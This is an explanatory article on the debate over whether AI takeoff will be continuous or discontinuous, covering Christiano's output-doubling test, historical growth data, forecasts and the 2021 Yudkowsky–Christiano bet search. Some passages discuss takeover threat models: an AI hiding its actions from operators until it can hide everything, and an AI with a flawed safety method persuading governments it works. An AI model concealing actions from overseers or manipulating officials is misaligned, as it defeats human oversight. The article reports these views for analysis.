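# Bets and predictions that test whether AI takeoff will be continuous or discontinuous

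## What the two sides dispute and how a bet can test it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. Some people who expect a takeoff think it will be continuous, meaning that each powerful AI system will follow a slightly weaker one with nearly as much impact, so the world will change through many visible steps. Others expect a discontinuous takeoff, in which a decisive system arrives without earlier systems that had nearly as much impact, perhaps while the world still looks ordinary. Many writers call a continuous takeoff "slow", "soft" or "gradual" and a discontinuous one "fast" or "hard".

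The dispute goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Hanson expected change to take decades or centuries, as in the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the transition to vastly superhuman AI to take between a few hours and a few years.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making powerful AI systems reliably do what their makers intend), argued for gradual takeoff in a February 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in September 2021, then spent two hours in a chat room with Christiano looking for something to bet on. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is bad-tempered in places but is the most direct record of the disagreement.

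Christiano and Yudkowsky both think AI will probably far exceed human ability one day, and that the last stretch could go very quickly. They disagree about what happens before that stretch. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion to his essay, Christiano expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by the time anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year, and then everyone dies within seconds. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

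### Why Christiano expects steps

Christiano's argument rests on two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good version, so it usually comes first. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as the AGI itself. If both are true, AI should have very large effects on the world before it has overwhelming ones. He thinks the history of technology supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

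Christiano expects competition for profit to keep AI progress continuous. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a less capable system that could still transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Competitors seeking those profits would therefore build the intermediate systems. This argument is strongest in a crowded, well-funded field, and Christiano allows for jumps elsewhere. He attributes the leap made by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, to a large laboratory taking over a problem on which individual programmers had previously led progress.

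### Why Yudkowsky expects a jump

Yudkowsky grants that a weaker system will come first but denies that it must have nearly the same impact. He rejects the idea that a predecessor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical at the University of Chicago, it was nearly complete but could not sustain a chain reaction.

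In a nuclear pile, a smooth change in input can produce an abrupt change in output. Each generation of neutrons in a chain reaction produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. At a factor of 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after ten thousand generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky suspects that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI systems that make the next improvement, has a similar threshold, below which the gains peter out and above which they compound.

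His other main evidence comes from biology. Chimpanzees have, on his estimate, at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans, but they are nowhere near being able to reach the Moon. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so some modest change to an ape's brain must have been enough to open up a huge number of new domains at once. Selection had shaped the human brain for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbours, yet humans could much later use it to build nuclear plants.

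Yudkowsky also thinks the world has thresholds, however AI ability grows. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave until it is certain it can hide everything. Regulation creates a similar threshold for useful products. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes years. So intermediate systems might exist and barely affect economic figures.

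### How far the replies go

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could lie unused for millions of years. AI developers, he argues, select for usefulness all the time and will pick up such improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky agrees that if people optimise for generality, the curve should look at least somewhat different from the evolutionary one, but he does not accept that it will therefore be smooth.

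Human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in generality. It doesn't show how often AI developers will run into such changes, or whether they will first find partial versions that are already worth a great deal of money, so the analogy seems to offer neither side much further support. It also gives only a rough idea of timing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses a deliberately crude conversion in which the seven million years between chimpanzee and human, out of 500 million years of animal evolution, correspond to roughly one year of the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the intermediate species would have given about a year's notice.

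Christiano argues that an AI mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and will already have sped up research. Yudkowsky replies that "before" might mean a month, or an hour. The same essay objects to the comparison with the pile because AI research has no obvious counterpart to the neutrons a pile loses, so any system that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold. Diminishing returns could be that counterpart, though. If each gain in ability makes possible another only nine-tenths as large, the gains add up to ten times the first, but if each makes possible a slightly larger one, their total has no limit. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of which case AI research is in.

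Both men rely on favourite comparisons. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano cites chess engines, ships, computers and the long record of economic growth. With so many technologies to choose from, a debater can find support for almost any answer, which is a good reason to ask what each view predicts about AI in particular.

### Jumps and dates

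Continuity is a separate question from calendar speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions appear in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also defined the speed of takeoff by elapsed time. Christiano defines "slow" by the order of events: world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Such a takeoff can still be quick. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model is the subject of *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* is a complaint about this confusion. A forecast that AI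 will reach some level by 2030 is therefore, on its face, about dates, and someone who expects rapid smooth progress can win a bet on it as easily as someone who expects a leap.

### Why the shape matters for alignment

If takeoff is continuous, researchers can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and watch them fail while the failures are still survivable, and governments get some time to react. If it is discontinuous, researchers must develop the necessary theory beforehand, without trial and error on anything close to the real system. This suggests that continuity is safer, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends that conclusion. But a continuous takeoff isn't safe by default. Yudkowsky expects operators who see early warning signs to misread them, or to understand them and still be unable to fix the problem. *How do takeoff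 speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that when danger grows gradually, researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating the risk.

### What makes a prediction a good test

A prediction can help decide between the two views only if its probability differs between them. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed event under one view divided by its probability under the other.

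In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chance that the best score on some test of AI will rise more in a single month of next year than it did in all of this year. Carla expects continuous progress and gives this 20%. Dan expects jumps and gives it 40%. If the jump happens, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 20, or 2, in favour of Dan's view, and he gains one bit of credit over Carla. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 4 would be worth two bits. If no jump happens, Carla gave the actual outcome 80% and Dan gave it 60%, so the ratio is about 1.33 in her favour and she gains about 0.4 bits over him.

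An onlooker who starts at 50% for each view would move to 67% for Dan's view after a jump, or down to 43% after a year without one. Both shifts are modest. Several such results would add up to more, provided the questions are independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on whether one company releases one strong model provide little more evidence than a single forecast. The probabilities also have to follow from each side's view of takeoff. If Dan said 40% because he happened to know that particular test well, his success would mostly be evidence of that knowledge rather than support for his view.

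The prediction must also resolve before the event in dispute, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to meet. Christiano expects steady growth, but Yudkowsky's view also allows for steady growth until a sudden end, so for most of the time the two views predict the same data. During the chat, Christiano proposed betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, compared with the 3–4% usual at the time. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would seem to support Christiano's view if AI were clearly the cause. But Christiano told him "you don't get to win until doom", because only Christiano could win the bet early.

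A view that implies nothing unusual until the last moment may still be correct, but Christiano argued that its holder can't claim credit for what happens before then. If Yudkowsky wanted to say that events had surprised people like Christiano, he had to state his own predictions beforehand.

Fixing the terms in advance matters because people can interpret the same takeoff to fit either view afterwards. Yudkowsky predicted that after any takeoff, however abrupt, someone would be able to point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about progress on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. A graph of IQ on a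 logarithmic scale shows a straight line throughout, but a graph of social impact shows a sudden jump, so if the graph were chosen afterwards, that choice would decide who won the bet.

The two sides can make a vague claim testable by operationalizing it, which means restating it as something an observer could judge true or false and agreeing beforehand on the measure, the threshold and the deadline. Even a numerical threshold can need revision. Yudkowsky noticed a problem with the 10% growth proposal almost as soon as Christiano made it. After a pandemic year with no growth, measured growth might reach 10% because the world economy was rebounding, without any help from AI.

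## The test based on the doubling of world output

In his 2018 essay, Christiano restated the claim that AI will change the world through visible steps as a prediction about world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He predicted that output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. Many people who write about takeoff now use the four-year version to define a slow takeoff, including some who think it is a poor definition.

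Christiano chose output because he regards it as a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, such as large military advantages. He expected AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100%, and thought the gap would probably be years.

### What the criterion requires

World output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year on average (a factor of 2^(1/4)). The growth doesn't have to be even, so successive years of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% would also be enough. Output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. For the longer pair of doubling times, the average rates are about 9% a year over eight years and 41% a year over two.

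The world economy is growing at about a sixth of the rate needed to double output in four years. In its latest *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026), the International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

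AI is already supporting world growth, though not in the way Christiano had in mind. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called accelerating investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the machines inside ever make anyone more productive. IMF staff wrote that it remains to be seen whether this boost to demand will turn into productivity growth, according to 后歆桐's *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A four-year doubling of world output would almost certainly require that productivity growth.

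The word "before" in the criterion also needs a fixed meaning. If output doubles during 2035 alone, it will normally have at least doubled over 2032–2035 too, and a judge could count those four years as the slower doubling, which would make the test almost impossible to fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took the criterion to mean that the slower doubling must finish before the faster one starts.

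### How smooth growth can fail the test

In a later discussion of the criterion, Christiano used a simple model to find its boundary. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output. In the most basic version, human output stays constant at 1, while AI output, *a*, grows by a fixed factor *g* each year.

World output is then 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year from now. The first one-year doubling starts when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was *a*/*g*⁴, so the world passes the test if 1 + *a* is at least 2(1 + *a*/*g*⁴).

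| Yearly multiple of AI output (*g*) | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | World output then | World output four years earlier | Growth over those four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 | 2.85-fold | Pass |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 1.98-fold | Narrow fail |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.50-fold | Fail |

The exact border is at *g* ≈ 2.97. Christiano put it at about 3 and noted that some growth in human output would move the *g* = 3 case across the border. If human output grows by 3% a year, the border moves up to about 3.2.

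AI output doesn't jump in any of these cases. With *g* = 4, it climbs from 0.2% of human output to 0.8%, 3%, 12.5% and then 50%, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. World output grows by about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 33% in those four years, and by 100% in the next. This fails Christiano's criterion, but people would see at least one year of extremely fast growth before the doubling, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario growth stays ordinary until the end. A failed test could therefore mean either that there was a sudden leap or that AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling.

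The eight-year version is much stricter in this model. AI output multiplies by *g*² over two years, so *g*² has to stay below about 2.97, and *g* below about 1.72. An AI sector that grows 2.5-fold a year passes the four-year test easily but fails the eight-year one. Christiano introduced the eight-year comparison with "similarly", but the two tests aren't interchangeable for a bettor.

When he discussed the model, Christiano thought that the output of general AI systems was growing more than threefold a year, from a base he guessed to be in the billions of dollars. That growth alone would point to failure, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. The main one he described was complementarity, meaning that humans and AI systems together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone.

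A small change to the model shows how much this can matter. If working together adds a bonus of √*a*, world output is 1 + *a* + √*a*. With *g* still at 4, the first one-year doubling still starts when AI output is 0.5, but world output is then 2.21, more than double its level of 1.05 four years earlier, so the world passes the test. The form of the bonus is invented, and a bonus half as large wouldn't be enough to pass.

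Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one kind of complementarity, from differences in the length of task that AI and people can handle, would be enough on its own to make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant thought complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice. One argument for that view is that removing people from a process entirely brings large advantages, so firms may pass quickly through the stage at which humans and AI work side by side. The size of the boost from complementarity is an empirical question, and it could determine the test's result without showing whether AI abilities had jumped.

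### Fast doublings in economic history

Christiano meant to set the threshold beyond anything in the historical record. AI Impacts published a study checking whether he had succeeded. Its corresponding author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later became one of the criterion's main critics. The study used Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which came from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that had taken no more than four times as long.

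Almost every doubling of world output came after an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. The clearest exception was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other probable exception was the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which took 6,000 years. No earlier doubling seems to have taken 24,000 years or less. This exception roughly coincides with the start of farming, around 9000 BC.

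One later case came close to being an exception. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before that, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts regarded this as a different kind of event because output fell between 1100 and 1300. The Industrial Revolution isn't among the exceptions, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff.

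The weak point is the data, which are so coarse that the estimates could easily miss a doubling or show one that never happened. For the older exception, AI Impacts had so few figures that it had to extrapolate. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which implies about 45,000 years at a steady pace. The study also carried a note from May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there after the update that September.

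Even if the figures are right, the two exceptions probably belong to a single event, the spread of agriculture. One fast takeoff is too few to give a useful base rate, but it shows that crossing the threshold has a precedent. Christiano later described a failure of his test as probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. The exceptions give some support to the view that AI is a change as deep as farming, while the rest of the table supports the view that it is another industrial revolution.

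### Whether the economy could grow that fast

Growth of 19% a year sounds implausible to most economists, let alone 100%. The usual argument that it's possible is about the supply of workers. In an ordinary economy, adding more machines brings diminishing returns because the number of people who can use them grows slowly. If AI systems and robots can do people's work too, the economy can manufacture its own workforce. Output could then double in a year if the world's machines, factories and power stations could build a second set of themselves in that time, or a smaller but correspondingly better designed set.

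Some researchers reach similar conclusions by extrapolating history. David Roodman fitted a model to thousands of years of world output, and its median projection reaches infinity in 2047. No real economy can do that, but the curve reflects the tendency of growth, over the very long run, to speed up as the economy got larger. A curve of this shape passes Christiano's test. In the simplest such curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and output triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts. It passes the eight-year version of the test by the same margin. However, the trend hasn't held over the past century or so, which is one of the standard reasons for doubting it.

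Kokotajlo raised a different objection to this kind of forecast in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He compared such forecasts to extrapolating global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Faster growth would be an effect of powerful AI, so the growth record is an odd basis for predicting when powerful AI will arrive.

Adoption takes time as well. Firms had to reorganise at considerable cost before they could benefit from the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer, and growth can even slow during such a reorganisation. If AI follows the same pattern, its abilities could improve in many small steps while barely raising world output. The world would then fail the test because firms were slow to change, even though a series of weaker systems had come before the decisive one.

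According to Kokotajlo, Christiano answers that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies will be able to deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This is plausible for software that people can use as soon as it is released, but less plausible for hospitals, housing and power grids, which make up a large part of what an economy produces.

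Regulation could add further delay, as Yudkowsky stressed in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expected, for instance, that AI would become able to drive cars but that regulation would keep it off the road. But Christiano's four-year doubling might not need every regulator in the world to cooperate. If a permissive country produced a quarter of world output and the rest of the world didn't grow at all, that country would have to grow fivefold in four years to double the total. That is about 50% a year, which is a demanding rate.

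### What a price index can miss

Statisticians measure real output by adjusting spending for changes in prices, so the result depends on which goods they count and how much weight they give each one. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, half of it for things AI can make and half for things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same spending buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same spending buys 2.0 times as much. Measured output would be only about 10% higher in the second case, even though that world would be far stranger.

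Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on the value given to AI research and development compared with other mental work. He thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely if accountants valued that research at the full present value of everything it would later make possible. Statistical offices don't value it this way. A bet on the criterion would therefore need to name the statistical series in advance, and a forecaster could lose it for reasons that have very little to do with AI.

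Tom Davidson measures takeoff by AI's capabilities instead of world output, as the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2100, there is about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance that it takes less than three years and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. Slow adoption doesn't distort this measure, because it counts the tasks AI could do, whether or not firms use AI for them. However, nobody publishes an official figure for the share of tasks AI could automate, whereas the IMF publishes world growth every year.

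### Whether the decisive events would come first

Kokotajlo's main criticism would apply even to a perfect measure of output. He argued that what matters for AI risk is the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. It might be the day an AI takes over, but more likely it would come earlier, perhaps when a company deploys or finishes training a dangerous system. Kokotajlo thought there was a good chance that this point would come before growth accelerated.

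He argues that the AI abilities that would speed up the world economy may differ from those that would lead to a point of no return, and that there is no particular reason for the two lags to match. Automating a large part of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, then years of building factories and displacing established firms. A single very clever system could become the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many good products need to take over a market.

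An AI built with a defective safety method might not need to conquer anything, only to help persuade governments that the method worked and that its critics are paranoid. Many respected people would presumably be saying so already. Kokotajlo also considered a cold war in which rival powers keep their best AI to themselves, so technology that could raise growth never reaches the market.

Kokotajlo offered the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Much of the world had decisively lost control before then. Kokotajlo warned against leaning heavily on the analogy, and he later said he took an objection of Christiano's to it seriously. The conquests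 are also an odd precedent for a sudden takeoff, because they took centuries and look more like a series of visible steps that did not show up in economic figures.

Kokotajlo described two futures, one for each way the test could give the wrong answer about whether a takeoff was gradual. In one, highly profitable AI products have alarmed everyone, many different systems compete, and there have been plenty of smaller failures to learn from. But the products take years to spread through the economy, and a far more powerful system arrives before they do. Economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period at 30%. This takeoff fails the test even though it was gradual in every way that matters for safety.

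In the other scenario, a government takes over the major computing centres and builds a human-level AI with few warning signs. The system costs $10,000 for each hour of its own thinking and faces restrictions, so it barely affects the economy at first, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years, and only after that does it double in a single year. The world therefore passes the test, even though the decisive moment came suddenly and long before these doublings.

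He would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether progress is spread across many projects, and whether the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer to what people care about, as he says, but they are much harder to bet on because two honest judges could disagree about whether most of them held in 2026.

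Christiano told Kokotajlo that he wasn't convinced and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Their disagreement is mostly about lags, which nobody has measured for AI anywhere near this powerful. The criticism makes failing the test weaker evidence for a discontinuity, because a long series of gradually improving systems might change politics, war and research before it changed the growth figures. It doesn't show that takeoff will be discontinuous.

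### The probabilities people have stated

Christiano originally gave about a 30% chance that a one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it, leaving 70% for the slow branch. He later raised his probability of this outcome, which would fail the test, to somewhere between 40% and 50%. He explained that almost all of that probability lay in worlds close to the border, such as those with *g* a little above 3, so the change was a smaller concession to the other side than it looks. Over the same period, his probability for the much more abrupt scenarios that Yudkowsky describes fell below 10%.

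Kokotajlo gave a fast takeoff 70% in the intuitive sense of the word, and about 85% by the doubling criterion.

Yudkowsky didn't state a number. He would accept the criterion if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. On those terms, he thought it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first, meaning that any of several reasons might be enough. He expects world output to stay on trend until the end because so many forces pull it back when it strays. For a four-year doubling to come first, AI developers would also have to miss the more general kind of intelligence he expects them to find, for long enough that shallower systems could spread through the whole economy.

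His colleague Rob Bensinger spelled out what a four-year doubling would require on this view. Sufficiently useful AI short of superintelligence must be possible, and nobody can reach superintelligence within four years, whether through that AI or by another route. People must choose to build the useful systems and must apply them across the economy, and regulators must allow it. Yudkowsky agreed with the summary. A reader then guessed that he gave about 5% to a soft takeoff, 80% to a hard one and 15% to something else.

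The six conditions aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 12% if each is 70%, understates the chance that all of them hold. If useful systems are possible and could earn trillions of dollars, developers will probably build them and businesses will probably want to apply them, which is Christiano's argument from competition. The two conditions about superintelligence are also strongly correlated. The list is a good reason to think that passing the test requires quite specific circumstances, but it can't by itself justify a probability as low as 5%.

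Forecasters with no stake in the original argument have mostly given probabilities near 50%. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 222 forecasters gave the criterion a community forecast of 57% in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (Metaculus, 2018). WilliamKiely (2020), a user of the site, asked in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* whether any four-year doubling would occur before 2050, and 92 forecasters gave that 43%.

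Those two figures are inconsistent if 2050 is the deadline for both, since the first question's condition can't be met without a four-year doubling. The most likely explanations are that different people answered, or that people answering the first question considered the order of events but ignored the date. Either way, 57% is only a rough indication of opinion. A companion question about eight-year and two-year doublings stood at 61% with 45 forecasters. Under the two-part model, one would expect a lower figure than for the four-year version, but the question only requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one finishes, which would almost always happen in a steadily growing economy.

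Other Metaculus forecasts imply that very fast growth is likely but decades away. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Their median date for world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% was January 2055.

### How short timelines change the odds

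Kokotajlo has since argued that rapid AI progress makes failing the test more likely. He thinks world output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists, so the test can be passed only if weaker systems are widely used for long enough to double the economy first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, he argues, there isn't time for that. He says Christiano agrees that AGI within about ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff by this definition.

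The table shows how fast world output would have to grow after 2027 to pass the test, if the IMF's growth figures for 2025 to 2027 prove correct. These rates give an idea of how quickly the time left to pass is running out.

| First one-year doubling starts | Output must double over | Growth needed after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 2025–2028 | 81% in 2028 |
| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 37% a year for two years |
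| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 25% a year for three years |
| January 2032 | 2028–2031 | 19% a year for four years |

If a one-year doubling begins in 2029, the world will almost certainly have failed the test. If it begins in 2030, passing would require growth to accelerate in 2028, which nothing in the current figures suggests. Someone who is confident of superintelligence before 2030 should therefore already expect failure, whatever they think about jumps in AI ability. When Christiano discussed this, he thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive in the 2030s, and he would have expected ordinary growth in 2026.

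### What would settle it

The test is unresolved because world output has not doubled in four years, let alone one, in modern times. Growth figures so far provide little evidence for one view over the other, because both allow for ordinary growth at this stage.

If Christiano gives a pass a probability of 50–60% and Yudkowsky gives it about 5%, as the reader guessed, a pass would be fairly strong evidence for Christiano's view, with a likelihood ratio between 10 and 12, or about three and a half bits. A fail would favour Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of only about 2, or roughly one bit. It would be even weaker evidence of a sudden leap if growth had passed through 9% and 33% on the way.

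To resolve the question, a judge would need annual figures for inflation-adjusted world output and a prior agreement on whose figures to use. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power in its headline growth rate, while the World Bank uses market exchange rates, so the two can differ for the same year. The judge should also require output to reach double its previous peak. Otherwise, a four-year recovery from a war that halved output would count as a slow takeoff.

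The earliest sign of a pass would be annual world economic growth near 10%, the level Christiano proposed for a bet in 2021, followed by years of even faster growth clearly caused by AI. A one-year doubling would also show up in growth statistics if people survived it, but Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, which would leave no one to compile them.

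## The 2021 search for a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The doubling test may take decades to resolve, so Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet that would show sooner whose views on AI were more reliable. They returned to the search several times after their first chat on 14 September 2021. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, joined them on 21 September, restated each man's view to the other and kept proposing questions. Carl Shulman, Richard Ngo and Rob Bensinger took part in a later session, and the argument continued in public comments that November.

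The search produced one bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they had also looked for claims Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction too. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days".

Christiano offered to bet on the commercial value of language models, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries or any other quantity, and let Yudkowsky pick. He liked numbers because the two of them would probably disagree about any given one, but Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think I know numbers."

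### Events that would favour Christiano

The main candidate in the first chat was the bet on a year of 10% world economic growth. Christiano thought such a year very likely, but the bet had no deadline, so only he could win it before the world ended. If growth was still 3% in 2030, he could say that the 10% year was yet to come.

Yudkowsky then tried working backwards from the end, looking for strange events that would be more likely in the future Christiano expected. One was very high pay for ordinary programmers, which he first put at $20 million a year and later at $10 million for someone about as good as the programmer Mike Blume, presumably because AI would make programmers enormously productive before it replaced them. Christiano replied that he didn't know what kind of programmer Blume was, but that he didn't expect many people ever to earn that much for programming. He would therefore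 have bet against an event that Yudkowsky had proposed as evidence for Christiano's view.

Their discussion of spending on a single AI model had a similar result. Yudkowsky said that once particular AGI projects cost more than $50 billion, an onlooker should start to lean weakly towards Christiano's view. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by a ratio of 20, or more than four bits, unless he was overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted it. He was overestimating it, because Christiano's figure of roughly $10 trillion covered the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip manufacturing, research and data centres. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much on training one model until after people had dealt with the danger from misaligned AI. He suggested a milder version, about training runs costing $1 billion, which he assumed he considered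 much more likely than Yudkowsky did. The outcome wouldn't refute either view, but Christiano remarked, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

That remark points to a trade-off behind most of these failures. Yudkowsky picked extreme events because they would clearly fit the future Christiano described, but such events would come late, and Christiano didn't necessarily expect them either. A milder event would come sooner, but Yudkowsky's view would easily allow it too, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

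Self-duplicating factories were a partial exception, since both men agreed on what they would mean. If Tesla were preparing a factory that could build another, including its chips and solar panels, Yudkowsky would accept that Christiano's view was winning. Christiano expected highly automated factories, and later the automation of factory building, before the end. But he didn't expect even prototypes of factories that could build other factories in under two years until the world economy had doubled in four years, so this question would resolve no earlier than the growth bet, and again only Christiano could win it.

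### Events that would favour Yudkowsky

After naming several events that would support Christiano's view, Yudkowsky asked what would make Christiano worry that Yudkowsky was right. Christiano suggested AI that could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it was still small, or a DeepMind demonstration worth perhaps ten times the company's research costs. He also mentioned AI that looked far more capable than it proved in practice, but said it would take a lot of work to turn this into something they could judge.

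They came closer to a bet with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove it before AI had done much for the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. If Yudkowsky had said exactly 90%, the question would have been a far better test than most, because a proof arriving first would have favoured his view by a factor of 2.7, and growth arriving first would have favoured Christiano's by a factor of about 6.7.

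But Yudkowsky wouldn't say 90%. He was mainly confident that the growth wouldn't come. He gave the proof about a 65% chance of arriving before the end of the world if AI took relatively long, and 40% if the end was only about five years away. So in many of the futures he imagined, neither event happens and nobody wins the bet. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI, and wanted a good forecaster's estimate of that chance before betting even at 80%. Christiano decided that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because he had no firm idea where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI would learn to do.

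The most promising subject for a bet was a sudden gain in efficiency. Christiano expected such gains to shrink as more people worked in a field, so he would be surprised if a clever idea let a small team match the best existing results with a tenth of the computing power. He said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind did this in machine translation, matching its sister laboratory Google Brain, within the next year. A bet on this would have a deadline, and Yudkowsky could win it while the world was still running normally.

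Christiano had doubted that even the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, would count as such a large gain. During the discussion, he looked up the paper that introduced it. By his reading, transformers had matched earlier translation systems with about 100 times less computing for English to German and about 10 times less for English to French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view, but he still predicted that later gains would be smaller.

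The problem was how to measure the result. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the necessary comparisons for expensive models, and Christiano thought a real case would almost certainly be harder to judge than the transformer paper. A new system usually uses more computing power and data and includes several other improvements, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the gain came from one idea.

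### Where the two views agree

Some candidate bets failed because the two men gave the same answer. One was about when an AI would pass a full Turing test, in which capable judges try to tell the machine from a person and can't. Christiano didn't expect an AI to pass before the first four-year doubling. Yudkowsky didn't expect one to pass before the end of the world, and he expected no four-year doubling before then either, so neither man would have bet on an early pass.

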